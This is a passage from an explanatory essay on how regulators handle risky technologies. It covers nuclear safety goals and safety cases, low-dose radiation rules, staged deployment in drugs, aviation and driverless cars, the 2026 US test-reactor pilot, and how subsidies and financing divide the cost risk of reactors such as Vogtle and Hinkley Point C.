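This was worse than the switchboard example, because the same event created the need for backup power and destroyed the backup power. The risk of an accident was therefore roughly the risk of a large enough wave. A comparable tsunami had struck that coast in 869. If one comes about every thousand years, more reliable generators in the same basements can't reduce the risk of an accident below about one in a thousand per year.

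Fukushima also caused harm that the 1986 American goals leave out, because they count only deaths. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes, but radiation killed few people, if any. NRC records confirm that the commissioners set no goal for contaminated land or lost property.

Five power reactors worldwide have had severe meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the NRC's benchmark. The comparison is crude because one tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns and the total includes designs that nobody would license today. Still, a calculated risk of one in a million covers only the failures that the analysts thought of, and the British guidance itself warns against taking such a figure literally.

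### Rules, goals and safety cases

Regulators can turn a safety target into requirements for a plant in two broad ways. One is a prescriptive rule, which tells the company what to build. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, checking for air leaks with a candle, started a fire that burned the cables of several safety systems at once. The NRC responded with fire rules that, among other options, let a plant separate its backup cables with a three-hour fire barrier, or with 20 feet of clear space, which an inspector can measure, plus fire detectors and sprinklers.

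But many plants had already installed their cables. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a longtime critic of the NRC's enforcement, complained that nearly four dozen operating reactors had never met the 1981 fire rules. Some of this was legal, because the NRC granted exemptions and in 2004 began to allow an alternative based on risk assessment. Even so, a precise rule protects less than it appears to if much of the industry doesn't follow it.

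Prescriptive rules also create the need for exemptions, which Part 53 is meant to reduce. *Enabling Nuclear Innovation* (Finan 2016), a report for a group that promotes advanced reactors, found that developers were reluctant to apply until they knew the NRC would seriously consider their exemption requests. They also worried that requesting exemptions would make them seem to be avoiding safety rules.

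Under goal-based regulation, the regulator states the result it wants and the company shows how it will achieve it. In Britain, the company does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a stated use. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), inspectors judge the case against principles that the regulator first published in 1979. ONR argues that a regulator that writes design rules takes some of the responsibility for safety away from the company.

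In practice the two approaches are more similar than they sound. ONR expects a company to begin with "relevant good practice", which includes published standards and measures that have worked elsewhere, and to justify any departure from it. Much of a British safety case therefore shows compliance with standards that an American engineer would recognise. The main difference is that a British company has to keep asking whether it could reasonably do more.

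Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and the armed forces use them too. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, is the standard criticism of them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, prepared by BAE Systems and checked by another contractor, QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft and left many other hazards unresolved. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He wanted shorter documents that operators could understand and use, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger.

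The engineer Nancy Leveson makes a related criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she would have them try to show that it is unsafe. Neither criticism proves that prescriptive rules work better, since a company can treat those as paperwork too. But a safety case does depend heavily on a reader who knows enough to find the flaw and has the authority to reject it. (AI developers have begun to borrow the method.)

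### The dispute over small doses

Regulators also have to decide how far to reduce the small radiation doses that workers and neighbours receive in normal operation. Most use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose carries some risk of cancer and that doubling the dose doubles the risk. At the rate used in the 1992 British guidance, if 100,000 people each received one extra millisievert (a unit of radiation dose), five would eventually die of cancer as a result. About 25,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, so no study of that group could detect the extra five.

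If no dose is completely safe, as the model assumes, meeting a legal limit isn't enough. Companies must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ONR treats this as the same test as its gross-disproportion rule. POWER reported that in the United States, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to replace both the model and ALARA with what the order called "science-based" limits.

Critics of the model point out that cells repair some radiation damage and that studies of places with high natural radiation have mostly been inconclusive. They also argue that fear of small doses is itself harmful. Fukushima Prefecture attributes more than 2,000 deaths, many among elderly people, to the evacuation and its aftermath. Critics also say that ALARA has no natural stopping point, so companies spend money on dose reductions too small to matter.

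Defenders of the model cite better evidence from *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud, Laurier and colleagues, 2023), which followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, including among workers whose total dose was under 100 millisieverts. This makes it harder to argue that the risk disappears just below 100 millisieverts, but the study doesn't settle what happens at one or two, and differences in smoking could distort a result this small. The NRC had already rejected petitions to abandon the model in 2021.

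Regulators can keep the model and still decide when to stop spending. In 1983 the NRC adopted a trial guideline of $1,000 for each person-rem avoided (a person-rem is a dose of 10 millisieverts to one person). Using the British risk figure, that comes to about $2 million per cancer death prevented. A firm price, or a lower line like Britain's, would answer the complaint about endless reductions without anyone having to prove that small doses are harmless.

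The NRC has taken one step so far, in Part 53. An earlier draft required operators to run a programme keeping public doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Campbell reports that the final version drops the term, and that the NRC said its general radiation rules in Part 20 were sufficient. Those rules had their own ALARA requirement, so the immediate effect was smaller than it looked. In May 2026 the agency was still working on the wider change, which would mainly affect shielding, routine discharges and maintenance work, and would have little effect on the likelihood of a meltdown.

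### Supervision after licensing

A safety case or approved drawings describe the plant as it should be. To see how it is run, the NRC normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. They work from an office on the site, can go almost anywhere in the plant and watch work as it happens. The NRC moves them to another site after several years so that they don't become too close to the staff.

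Operators also report performance indicators, such as the rate of unplanned reactor shutdowns. The NRC rates each indicator green, white, yellow or red, from best to worst. More than three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation, for example, gets a white rating. The NRC rates inspection findings on the same colour scale, by how much the problem raises the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 is red. Worse ratings bring more inspections and, eventually, an order to shut down.

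This system can miss slow damage if the inspectors on site don't understand what they see. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had considered the plant a good performer, and its inspectors had known about acid deposits but hadn't recognised how serious they were.

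Regulators also have to decide whether old plants should meet new standards. In Britain, an operator periodically compares its plant with what the regulator would expect of a new one, and must close the gap unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit. In the United States, once a plant provides adequate protection, the NRC generally has to show that an upgrade would substantially improve safety and justify its cost. The burden of proof therefore falls on the operator in Britain and on the regulator in the United States. The American rule gives investors more certainty, but makes it harder to act on poorly understood dangers.

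The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because an accident at one company's plant could ruin them all. Verma and Williams quote an industry saying that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant and rates it. INPO shares the ratings with the other companies' chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

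Experienced operators can spot weaknesses that a government inspector might miss, and they can press for better than the legal minimum. INPO keeps its detailed reports confidential to encourage staff to speak openly, so the public can't check whether reviewers were too lenient with their colleagues. Peer review works best when companies have a strong shared interest in preventing each other's accidents and a regulator can shut down a plant that ignores the advice.

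The NRC is also changing its own supervision. In May 2026 POWER listed a rewrite of reactor oversight among the rules still under development.

### Did safety rules make reactors unaffordable?

American reactors became much more expensive to build while regulators were tightening the rules. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues tested whether the rules were to blame. They used detailed cost estimates for a standard type of American plant between 1976 and 1987 to calculate how much each item had contributed to the increase. They then split the cost of the containment, the strong building around the reactor, into the amount of material, the price of material, wages and the speed of the work.

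More than half of the increase in nuclear plant construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering work and the supervision of labour. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. Slow work on site was another large cause. In some recent projects, workers installed material up to 13 times more slowly than the industry's standard estimates.

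This is good evidence against the claim that thicker walls and extra pumps explain most of the problem. It is weaker evidence about regulation as a whole, because safety rules can also raise soft costs. A new requirement during construction means more engineering hours, more inspectors and crews waiting for revised drawings, all of which may appear in the accounts as supervision or low productivity. Poor management produces the same entries, and the study can't fully separate the two. It also covers only the United States, and for the years after 1987 it examines one building in detail instead of the whole plant.

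Relaxing the safety targets would therefore probably save less than critics of regulation in the industry expect. Finishing the design before building starts and keeping the rules stable until construction ends would address more of the costs that Eash-Gates and colleagues found, without allowing a higher risk of core damage.

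## Staged deployment: starting small and widening on evidence

Risk assessments and inspections mostly find failures that somebody thought to look for. Others show up only when people start using the technology. Regulators can limit the damage by letting a few people use it first, as medicine has long done.

### From a few volunteers to the whole market

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA its laboratory and animal results. The FDA then has 30 days to block the trial. If it doesn't, the company tests the drug in three phases, each with more people than the last.

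| Stage | Who takes the drug | What researchers measure | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | About 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Side effects, safe doses, how the body handles the drug | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Early signs of benefit, short-term side effects | 29% |
| Phase 3 | About 300 to 3,000 patients, sometimes many more | Benefit compared with a placebo or existing treatment, less common side effects | 58% |
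| FDA review | Nobody new | The whole record | 91% |
| After approval (phase 4) | Anyone with a prescription | Rare and long-term harms | |

The percentages come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the industry group BIO and two partners. Out of 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1, about 520 reach phase 2, 150 reach phase 3 and 79 reach the market. Companies drop some of the others for commercial reasons, not because they are harmful or ineffective. The steepest fall comes in phase 2, when researchers first properly test whether the drug works. Usually only a few hundred people have taken it by then.

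Staging also matters within a trial phase. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, one about every ten minutes. All six became critically ill within a day but survived. If the doctors had waited a day after the first dose, they would probably have injured one man instead of six. European guidance now recommends a gap between doses for the first volunteers.

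Some harms get through all three phases. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when a trial of the drug for a different use showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Tens of millions of people had taken it by then. Reports from doctors are useful for detecting unusual new illnesses, but heart attacks are common in older patients, and no doctor could tell which ones Vioxx had caused.

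Vioxx was an extreme case, but safety problems often emerge after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later led to a significant safety action, usually a stronger warning, but companies withdrew only three.

### What a clean trial can prove

A simple calculation shows why trials miss rare harms. Suppose each use of a product has a probability $p$ of causing a failure. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

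$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So if 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, there would still be 1,000 cases among a million patients. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 people with no cases, more than the number who got the vaccine in any of the main Covid-19 trials. If there is one case, the requirement rises to about 47,000 people.

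The rule depends on trials resembling later use, which they often don't. Drug trials tend to leave out frail patients and people taking several other medicines. The rule also depends on researchers recognising failures, and Vioxx shows how hard that can be without a comparison group.

### Approving first and confirming later

Patients with a fatal disease may die before a full phase 3 trial ends. In 1992, under pressure from the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on the drug's effect on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

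*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for 20 of them. The FDA had still given full approval to 29, because it sometimes accepts another surrogate measure as confirmation. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were unresolved.

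Many confirmatory trials are also late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had missed their original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, had spent over $18 billion in four years on 18 of the drugs with overdue trials.

Confirmatory trials can be delayed because a company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that could end its sales. Patients are also reluctant to join and risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the maker resisted withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

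A drug with an uncertain benefit can be worth trying for a dying patient, but approving it is much worse for society if no one ever finds out whether it works. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail. The power to require an early trial is probably more useful, because a company has the strongest reason to recruit patients before it can sell the drug.

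### Flying farther from an airport

Aviation regulators relaxed an old restriction in stages. For decades, US rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the aircraft's speed on one engine. As jet engines became more reliable, the FAA extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 for aircraft and airlines that qualified. These permissions are known as ETOPS.

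The main evidence is how often engines shut down in flight. The FAA's guidance called for a rate of about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for the 120-minute limit and 0.02 for the 180-minute limit. An airline also normally had to operate at the 120-minute limit for a year before it could apply for 180 minutes.

Consider a seven-hour flight with two engines, or 14 engine-hours. At the 120-minute standard, the chance that one engine fails and the other then fails during a two-hour diversion is roughly

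$$\left(14\times\frac{0.05}{1{,}000}\right)\times\left(2\times\frac{0.05}{1{,}000}\right)=\frac{7}{100{,}000{,}000}.$$

The same calculation for the 180-minute standard, with a three-hour diversion, gives about 1.7 in 100 million. The aircraft can fly much farther from an airport at about a quarter of the risk, because the engines' greater reliability outweighs the extra hour of diversion.

This assumes the two engines fail independently. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic after a badly fitted part caused a fuel leak and the crew fed more fuel into it. The pilots glided to the Azores and everyone survived. ETOPS programmes try to prevent such shared failures, for example by discouraging the same mechanic from doing the same job on both engines.

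Staging works well here because airliners fly millions of hours on ordinary routes and an engine failure near an airport is rarely a disaster, so regulators can gather plenty of evidence with little harm. Boeing later avoided the wait with the 777, which entered service in 1995 already permitted to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport. An unusually long test programme took the place of airline experience, and it helped that earlier twin-engine airliners had been flying routes far from airports for a decade.

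### When the test needs a licence

Somebody has to operate a new machine before there is any evidence from operating it. An aircraft maker can get an experimental airworthiness certificate from the FAA, which lets it fly a design that hasn't yet met the full standards. The maker can't carry paying passengers and generally has to keep away from densely populated areas, so most of the risk falls on test pilots who have agreed to it.

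Research reactors need permission to build and then to operate, but their licensing is lighter than normal. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to regulate them only as much as is needed to protect the public and national security. In 2016 Finan identified the lack of a clear route to a first demonstration as one of the two most serious barriers to new American reactors.

She proposed solving this by staging the review as well as the technology. A developer could ask for an early statement on whether its concept looked licensable, then seek decisions on particular technical questions, and only later pay for a full design review. This limits how much money investors lose on a bad design. It is separate from starting with a small test, which limits how many people the design can hurt, and a project can do either without the other.

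Several other industries require permission for dangerous research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the rules for reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs, pathogens and new chemicals to find lessons for AI systems used only inside the companies that build them. It found three recurring elements: risk assessment, disclosure of safety information, and limits on who has access.

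### Driverless cars in California

California requires a series of permits for driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles first lets a company test with a safety driver, then without one, and finally lets it put the cars into general use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company can carry passengers and charge them.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, got permission in June 2022 to charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco. In August 2023 the commission voted to allow paid rides citywide at any hour, despite objections from the fire department. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the motor vehicle department had the company halve its fleet.

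On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars weren't safe and the company had misrepresented their safety. According to the department, Cruise's first presentation to it left out the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection but hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise admitted in 2024 to submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

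The permits limited the harm because Cruise had a few hundred cars in San Francisco instead of many thousands across the state, and the department could stop them in a day. But the department depended on Cruise for much of the evidence, and a company has the most to lose from honest reporting when the evidence is bad.

The record also could not have shown that the cars were less likely than human drivers to kill someone. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/n rule to the American road death rate and calculated that this would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need over 12 years to cover that distance. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. Regulators therefore had to rely on minor crashes, simulations and judgement when they decided to widen the permits.

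### Reactors by the Fourth of July

The biggest recent experiment in staged reactor deployment began on the same day in May 2025 as the overhaul of the NRC. The White House's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025) ordered the department to approve at least three reactors in a pilot programme, with the goal of each reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

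The Department of Energy can authorise research reactors itself, so the companies didn't need an NRC licence for these tests. The department chose 11 projects from 10 companies, which agreed to pay their own costs. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) lists five steps for each project: a partnership agreement, an agreement on the approach to safety, a preliminary safety analysis, a final one, and a check that the company is ready to operate.

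| Reactor | Company | First critical in 2026 | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo-X test reactor | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Groves-1 | Oklo | 5 August | Private land in Texas |

The Department of Energy (2026) celebrated four reactors against a goal of three. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) notes that Unity came through a separate initiative, so the pilot programme reached three only with Aalo's reactor, 20 minutes into the final day. Freedom Bunker describes the goal as three reactors outside the national laboratories, and only Valar's qualified by the deadline. Even so, few people had expected the companies to come close. Two more reactors at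 a government research centre in Nevada brought the year's total to seven by late November.

These were mostly zero-power tests, which produce almost no heat. At Aalo's reactor, operators added fuel a little at a time and compared the neutron readings with their predictions until the chain reaction sustained itself. This is good evidence about the physics of the core, but little evidence that pumps, coolant and controls will work together when the reactor is hot. Valar made the same distinction in POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026): "Criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering." Valar's target for 4 July had been to produce power.

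For its next step, Aalo is assembling a full-scale model without nuclear fuel near the test reactor. The model will circulate 60,000 pounds of hot sodium coolant so that engineers can find leaks and bad welds before they put sodium and fuel together in a 10-megawatt plant. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026) report in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* that experts still expect such reactors to take years to supply much electricity.

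The department gained some of its speed by changing the rules. OPB's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that officials had cut security and environmental requirements and shown the new version to the companies but not to the public. The department published the rules a month later. The NRC was only consulted. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the department had asked universities for volunteers to help speed up safety reviews, and that about 30 experts were already working on them.

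The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* called the programme "a massive experiment in the deregulation of novel, untested nuclear facilities". This objection is weak for the zero-power tests, because a core that has barely run contains little of the radioactive material that makes accidents dangerous, but it becomes more serious as the companies run their reactors at power for months.

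### Reusing the results

Test data are worth more to a company if it can use them to get a commercial licence. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants rely on analyses and tests from reactors that the Energy or War Department has already authorised. Freedom Bunker reports that the rule takes effect on 25 November, and The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the NRC issued guidance for applicants two days earlier.

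According to ExecutiveGov, the rule requires a company to show how the earlier work meets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) requirements and to identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial plant, including differences in site and hazards. In its April proposal for the rule, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* (2026), the NRC said it expected to avoid duplicate technical reviews but couldn't estimate how much money this would save.

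Critics worried that the NRC would accept another department's lower standards. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the agency responded by adding language confirming that its own standards still apply and that it will review every application independently. But reviewing a safety analysis independently is hard without repeating some of it. The NRC has also been losing its most experienced staff, and a reviewer who lacks the time or knowledge to check an earlier analysis is more likely to trust it.

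Test data is more useful the more closely the test resembles the commercial plant. Last Energy's pilot uses the full-size core of its planned 20-megawatt reactor, so its measurements of the core should carry over well. Westinghouse's test reactor was one-fifth scale, so more of the full-size reactor's behavior has to be calculated.

No demonstration can directly prove that a reactor meets the NRC's benchmark for core damage. Radiant, another company in the programme, plans to run its reactor for the equivalent of 60 days at full power. By the 3/n rule, 60 days without an accident would show only that the accident rate is below about 18 a year. Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 years would take 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, more than all the world's reactors have accumulated. A test reactor can check the models behind a risk assessment, such as those that predict how hot the fuel gets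 when a pump stops, but the NRC still has to judge whether the assessment includes the right accidents.

### What staging is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when a pilot is worthwhile. Suppose a new technology brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is harmful, and the probability that it is harmful is 0.1. Releasing it to everyone at once has an expected value of

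$$0.9\times100-0.1\times1{,}000=-10.$$

Now suppose the government first allows 5 percent of the full use, and this reveals whether the technology is safe. If it is, everyone else gets it later, with those later benefits discounted by a factor of 0.9 for the delay. If it is harmful, the government stops. The value is

$$0.05\times(-10)+0.9\times0.9\times95\approx76.$$

A bad bet has become a good one, because the government pays only 5 percent of the possible loss to find out the truth. But suppose the pilot can cause the whole loss by itself:

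$$0.9\times5-0.1\times1{,}000+0.9\times0.9\times95\approx-19.$$

This is worse than releasing the technology all at once, since the government takes the same risk and also delays the benefit.

| Choice (invented numbers) | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never release | 0 |
| Release to everyone at once | −10 |
| 5% pilot that always reveals harm | 76 |
| 5% pilot that misses harm half the time | 34 |
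| 5% pilot that can cause the whole loss | −19 |

As the fourth row shows, a pilot can miss the danger half the time and still be much better than the alternatives, as long as its own harm stays small. Staging matters less for technologies that are very likely to be safe. If the probability of harm were 0.01 instead of 0.1, full release and a perfect pilot would both be worth about 89, and at any lower probability the delay would lose more value than the pilot saved.

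Most drug trials are like the third or fourth row. So are tests of very small reactors, which contain too little radioactive material to cause an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. A test on a large reactor can be like the last row, as at Chernobyl, where the reactor exploded during a safety test.

The example has only two steps, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman, who had generative AI in mind, let society choose how fast to adopt a technology while it learns about the danger. Unlike in the example, evidence in their basic model arrives with time even if nobody runs a pilot, so waiting is useful in itself. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more it can safely adopt. Their best path therefore starts slowly and then speeds up, much as the FAA first extended the limit for twin-engine aircraft and later let the 777 start at 180 minutes.

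Their most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This can happen when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, because a disaster would then destroy more. The result is surprising because waiting also means giving up more when a technology improves quickly, which seems to favor adopting it sooner.

In the model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly when they don't pay for all the damage they might cause. A uniform tax or restriction across industries helps but generally isn't enough, because the technology can be much more dangerous in one industry than in another.

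## Subsidy, financing and accident liability: who carries the financial risk

Careful review and staged testing take years, and investors charge for the wait. A bank that lends money in the first year of building a power plant charges interest for every year before the plant starts selling electricity, and any interest left unpaid during that time accrues interest as well.

Engineers usually quote a reactor's overnight cost, which is what it would cost if a company could build it at once and pay no interest. Suppose a company spends an overnight cost $C$ evenly over $T$ years, paying at the end of each year, and borrows everything at an interest rate $r$. On opening day it owes

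$$\frac{C}{T}\times\frac{(1+r)^T-1}{r}.$$

With an illustrative overnight cost of $5 billion, that comes to:

| Construction time | Interest rate | Owed on opening day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9% | $6.0 billion |
| 12 years | 9% | $8.4 billion |
| 12 years | 4% | $6.3 billion |

The slow plant costs $2.4 billion more than the quick one, although both contain the same concrete and steel. Cutting the interest rate to 4 percent saves almost as much as building the plant seven years faster, so governments that want reactors put a lot of effort into how companies finance them.

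In practice a long build also raises the overnight cost, because the company has to pay thousands of workers and rent expensive equipment for every extra day (*Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, 2018). *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) uses two cost models of a standard American plant, in 1987 dollars. In the better one, the plant has an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and takes 72 months to build. In the other, the figures are $2.53 billion and 98 months. The company then borrows 74 percent more money for 36 percent longer, so the interest bill more than doubles.

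### Why private investors stay away

Construction and financing make up about 80 percent of the total cost of nuclear power, according to *Flexible nuclear power and fluctuating renewables?* (2023). Investors therefore spend most of the money before the first sale, on a plant that has no other use. At 9 percent interest, a dollar of revenue 12 years from now is worth 36 cents today. Investors also have to guess what electricity and building materials will cost a decade ahead, and whether a future government will close the plant.

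First-of-a-kind plants are even harder to finance. Sam, Sainati and colleagues interviewed 25 experts on small modular reactors for *Measuring progress in a new energy technology deployment*. One said that "no one wants to be the first to get there" if it means risking financial disaster. Developers need money to prove a design, but they can't raise it until the design is proven.

### What each kind of support changes

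In a cost-shared demonstration, the government pays part of the construction bill as it comes in, as the US Department of Energy has agreed to do for TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. If the government paid half of the planned $5 billion, the owner of the plant that takes 12 years to build would owe $4.2 billion on opening day instead of $8.4 billion. But these grants are usually capped. If the overnight cost rose to $7.5 billion and the grant stayed at $2.5 billion, the owner would owe $8.4 billion, the same as if it had stayed on budget without a grant.

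With a loan guarantee, taxpayers promise to repay the lenders if the owner can't, so the lenders accept a lower interest rate. If the owner borrowed half the money at 4 percent and half at 9, it would owe $7.3 billion. Some of the saving comes at the taxpayers' expense, because they take on a risk the lenders would otherwise charge for.

A production tax credit pays a plant's owner for each unit of electricity the plant generates. In 2005 Congress offered a limited number of new reactors 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for their first eight years of operation. Taxpayers pay nothing for a plant that never opens, but the credit does little for a company struggling to finance construction. Credits worth $1 billion on opening day are worth about $650 million when discounted to the start of a five-year build, and $360 million when discounted to the start of a 12-year one.

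A fixed-price contract also pays only for electricity. It protects the owner from a fall in the market price, which may make borrowing cheaper, but the owner still bears the construction risk.

Under a regulated asset base, electricity customers start paying while the plant is under construction. A regulator approves the spending, and customers pay investors a return on it each year, so unpaid interest doesn't build up. In the example, customers would pay $2.5 billion over the 12 years and the owner would owe $5.0 billion on opening day. The total is $7.5 billion instead of $8.4 billion, but the $0.9 billion difference overstates the saving, because customers pay years earlier and a household with credit card debt pays much more than 9 percent to borrow. The real saving comes if investors accept a lower return because customers now share the risk. At a 4 percent return, customers would pay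 $1.1 billion during construction.

| Support for the 12-year plant | Owner owes on opening day | Who pays if construction costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.4 billion | Owner |
| Capped grant of $2.5 billion | $4.2 billion | Owner |
| Guarantee on half the borrowing | $7.3 billion | Owner, then taxpayers if it defaults |
| Production tax credit | $8.4 billion | Owner |
| Fixed-price contract | $8.4 billion, or less if lenders cut their rate | Owner |
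| Regulated asset base | $5.0 billion, after customers have paid $2.5 billion | Customers and investors, as the licence provides |

### Vogtle

Vogtle Units 3 and 4 received several of these at once. In 2008 the owners expected to spend $14.3 billion and start the reactors in 2016 and 2017, according to the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense (2018). The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution put the final cost at around $35 billion.

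The Department of Energy guaranteed $12 billion in loans to three of the plant's owners. The plant also qualified for the 2005 tax credit, worth up to about $2.2 billion for two reactors of this size. Georgia let the largest owner, Georgia Power, charge customers for financing costs during construction. Regulators estimated that these charges would reach $4.1 billion, as Fortune (2023) reported.

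The owners thought they had passed much of the construction risk to Westinghouse, which designed the reactors and had agreed to build them for a largely fixed price. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Its parent company, Toshiba, paid about $3.7 billion to settle its guarantee, and the owners had to cover the rest. Shavell found the same limit in liability law, where a promise to pay for all the damage is worth no more than the assets behind it.

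By 2018 the plant's expected cost had reached $27 billion, and the owners had to decide whether to stop. Fortune (2018) reported that the Trump administration had promised another $3.7 billion in guarantees if construction continued. That gave the owners another reason to continue, even if finishing the plant was not the cheapest way to get the electricity.

Consultants working for the state regulator's staff later criticised the project's management. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023) has sections on "imprudent management practices" and on deficient planning and reporting. Two months later the commission approved a settlement that charged customers $7.56 billion, according to S&P Global (2024). Georgia Power's parent company had to absorb more than $2 billion. Taxpayers haven't had to repay any of the guaranteed loans, but they carried the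 risk through the bankruptcy and six more years of construction.

Customers in South Carolina did worse, paying about $2 billion in advance for two reactors of the same design that the owners abandoned in 2017. The former chief executive of the main owner went to prison for misleading the public about the project's progress. Charging customers in advance lowers the cost of a plant that opens, but it also reduces the pressure on owners to admit that a plant is failing.

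### Two British contracts

Britain has tried two opposite ways of dividing the risk for nearly the same reactor. For Hinkley Point C, the government promised the French company EDF and its Chinese partner a fixed price of £92.50 per megawatt-hour for 35 years, in 2012 prices (it later fell to £89.50, or about £129 in 2025 prices). Customers pay the difference when the market price is lower and get it back when the market price is higher. The investors finance construction and bear any overrun. *Hinkley Point C* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that nobody had financed a nuclear plant this way before.

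This has protected customers. By early 2026 EDF's estimate of the cost had risen from £18 billion to at least £35 billion in 2015 prices, and the plant was five to seven years late. The price of its electricity didn't change, and EDF wrote more than £10 billion off the value of its investment.

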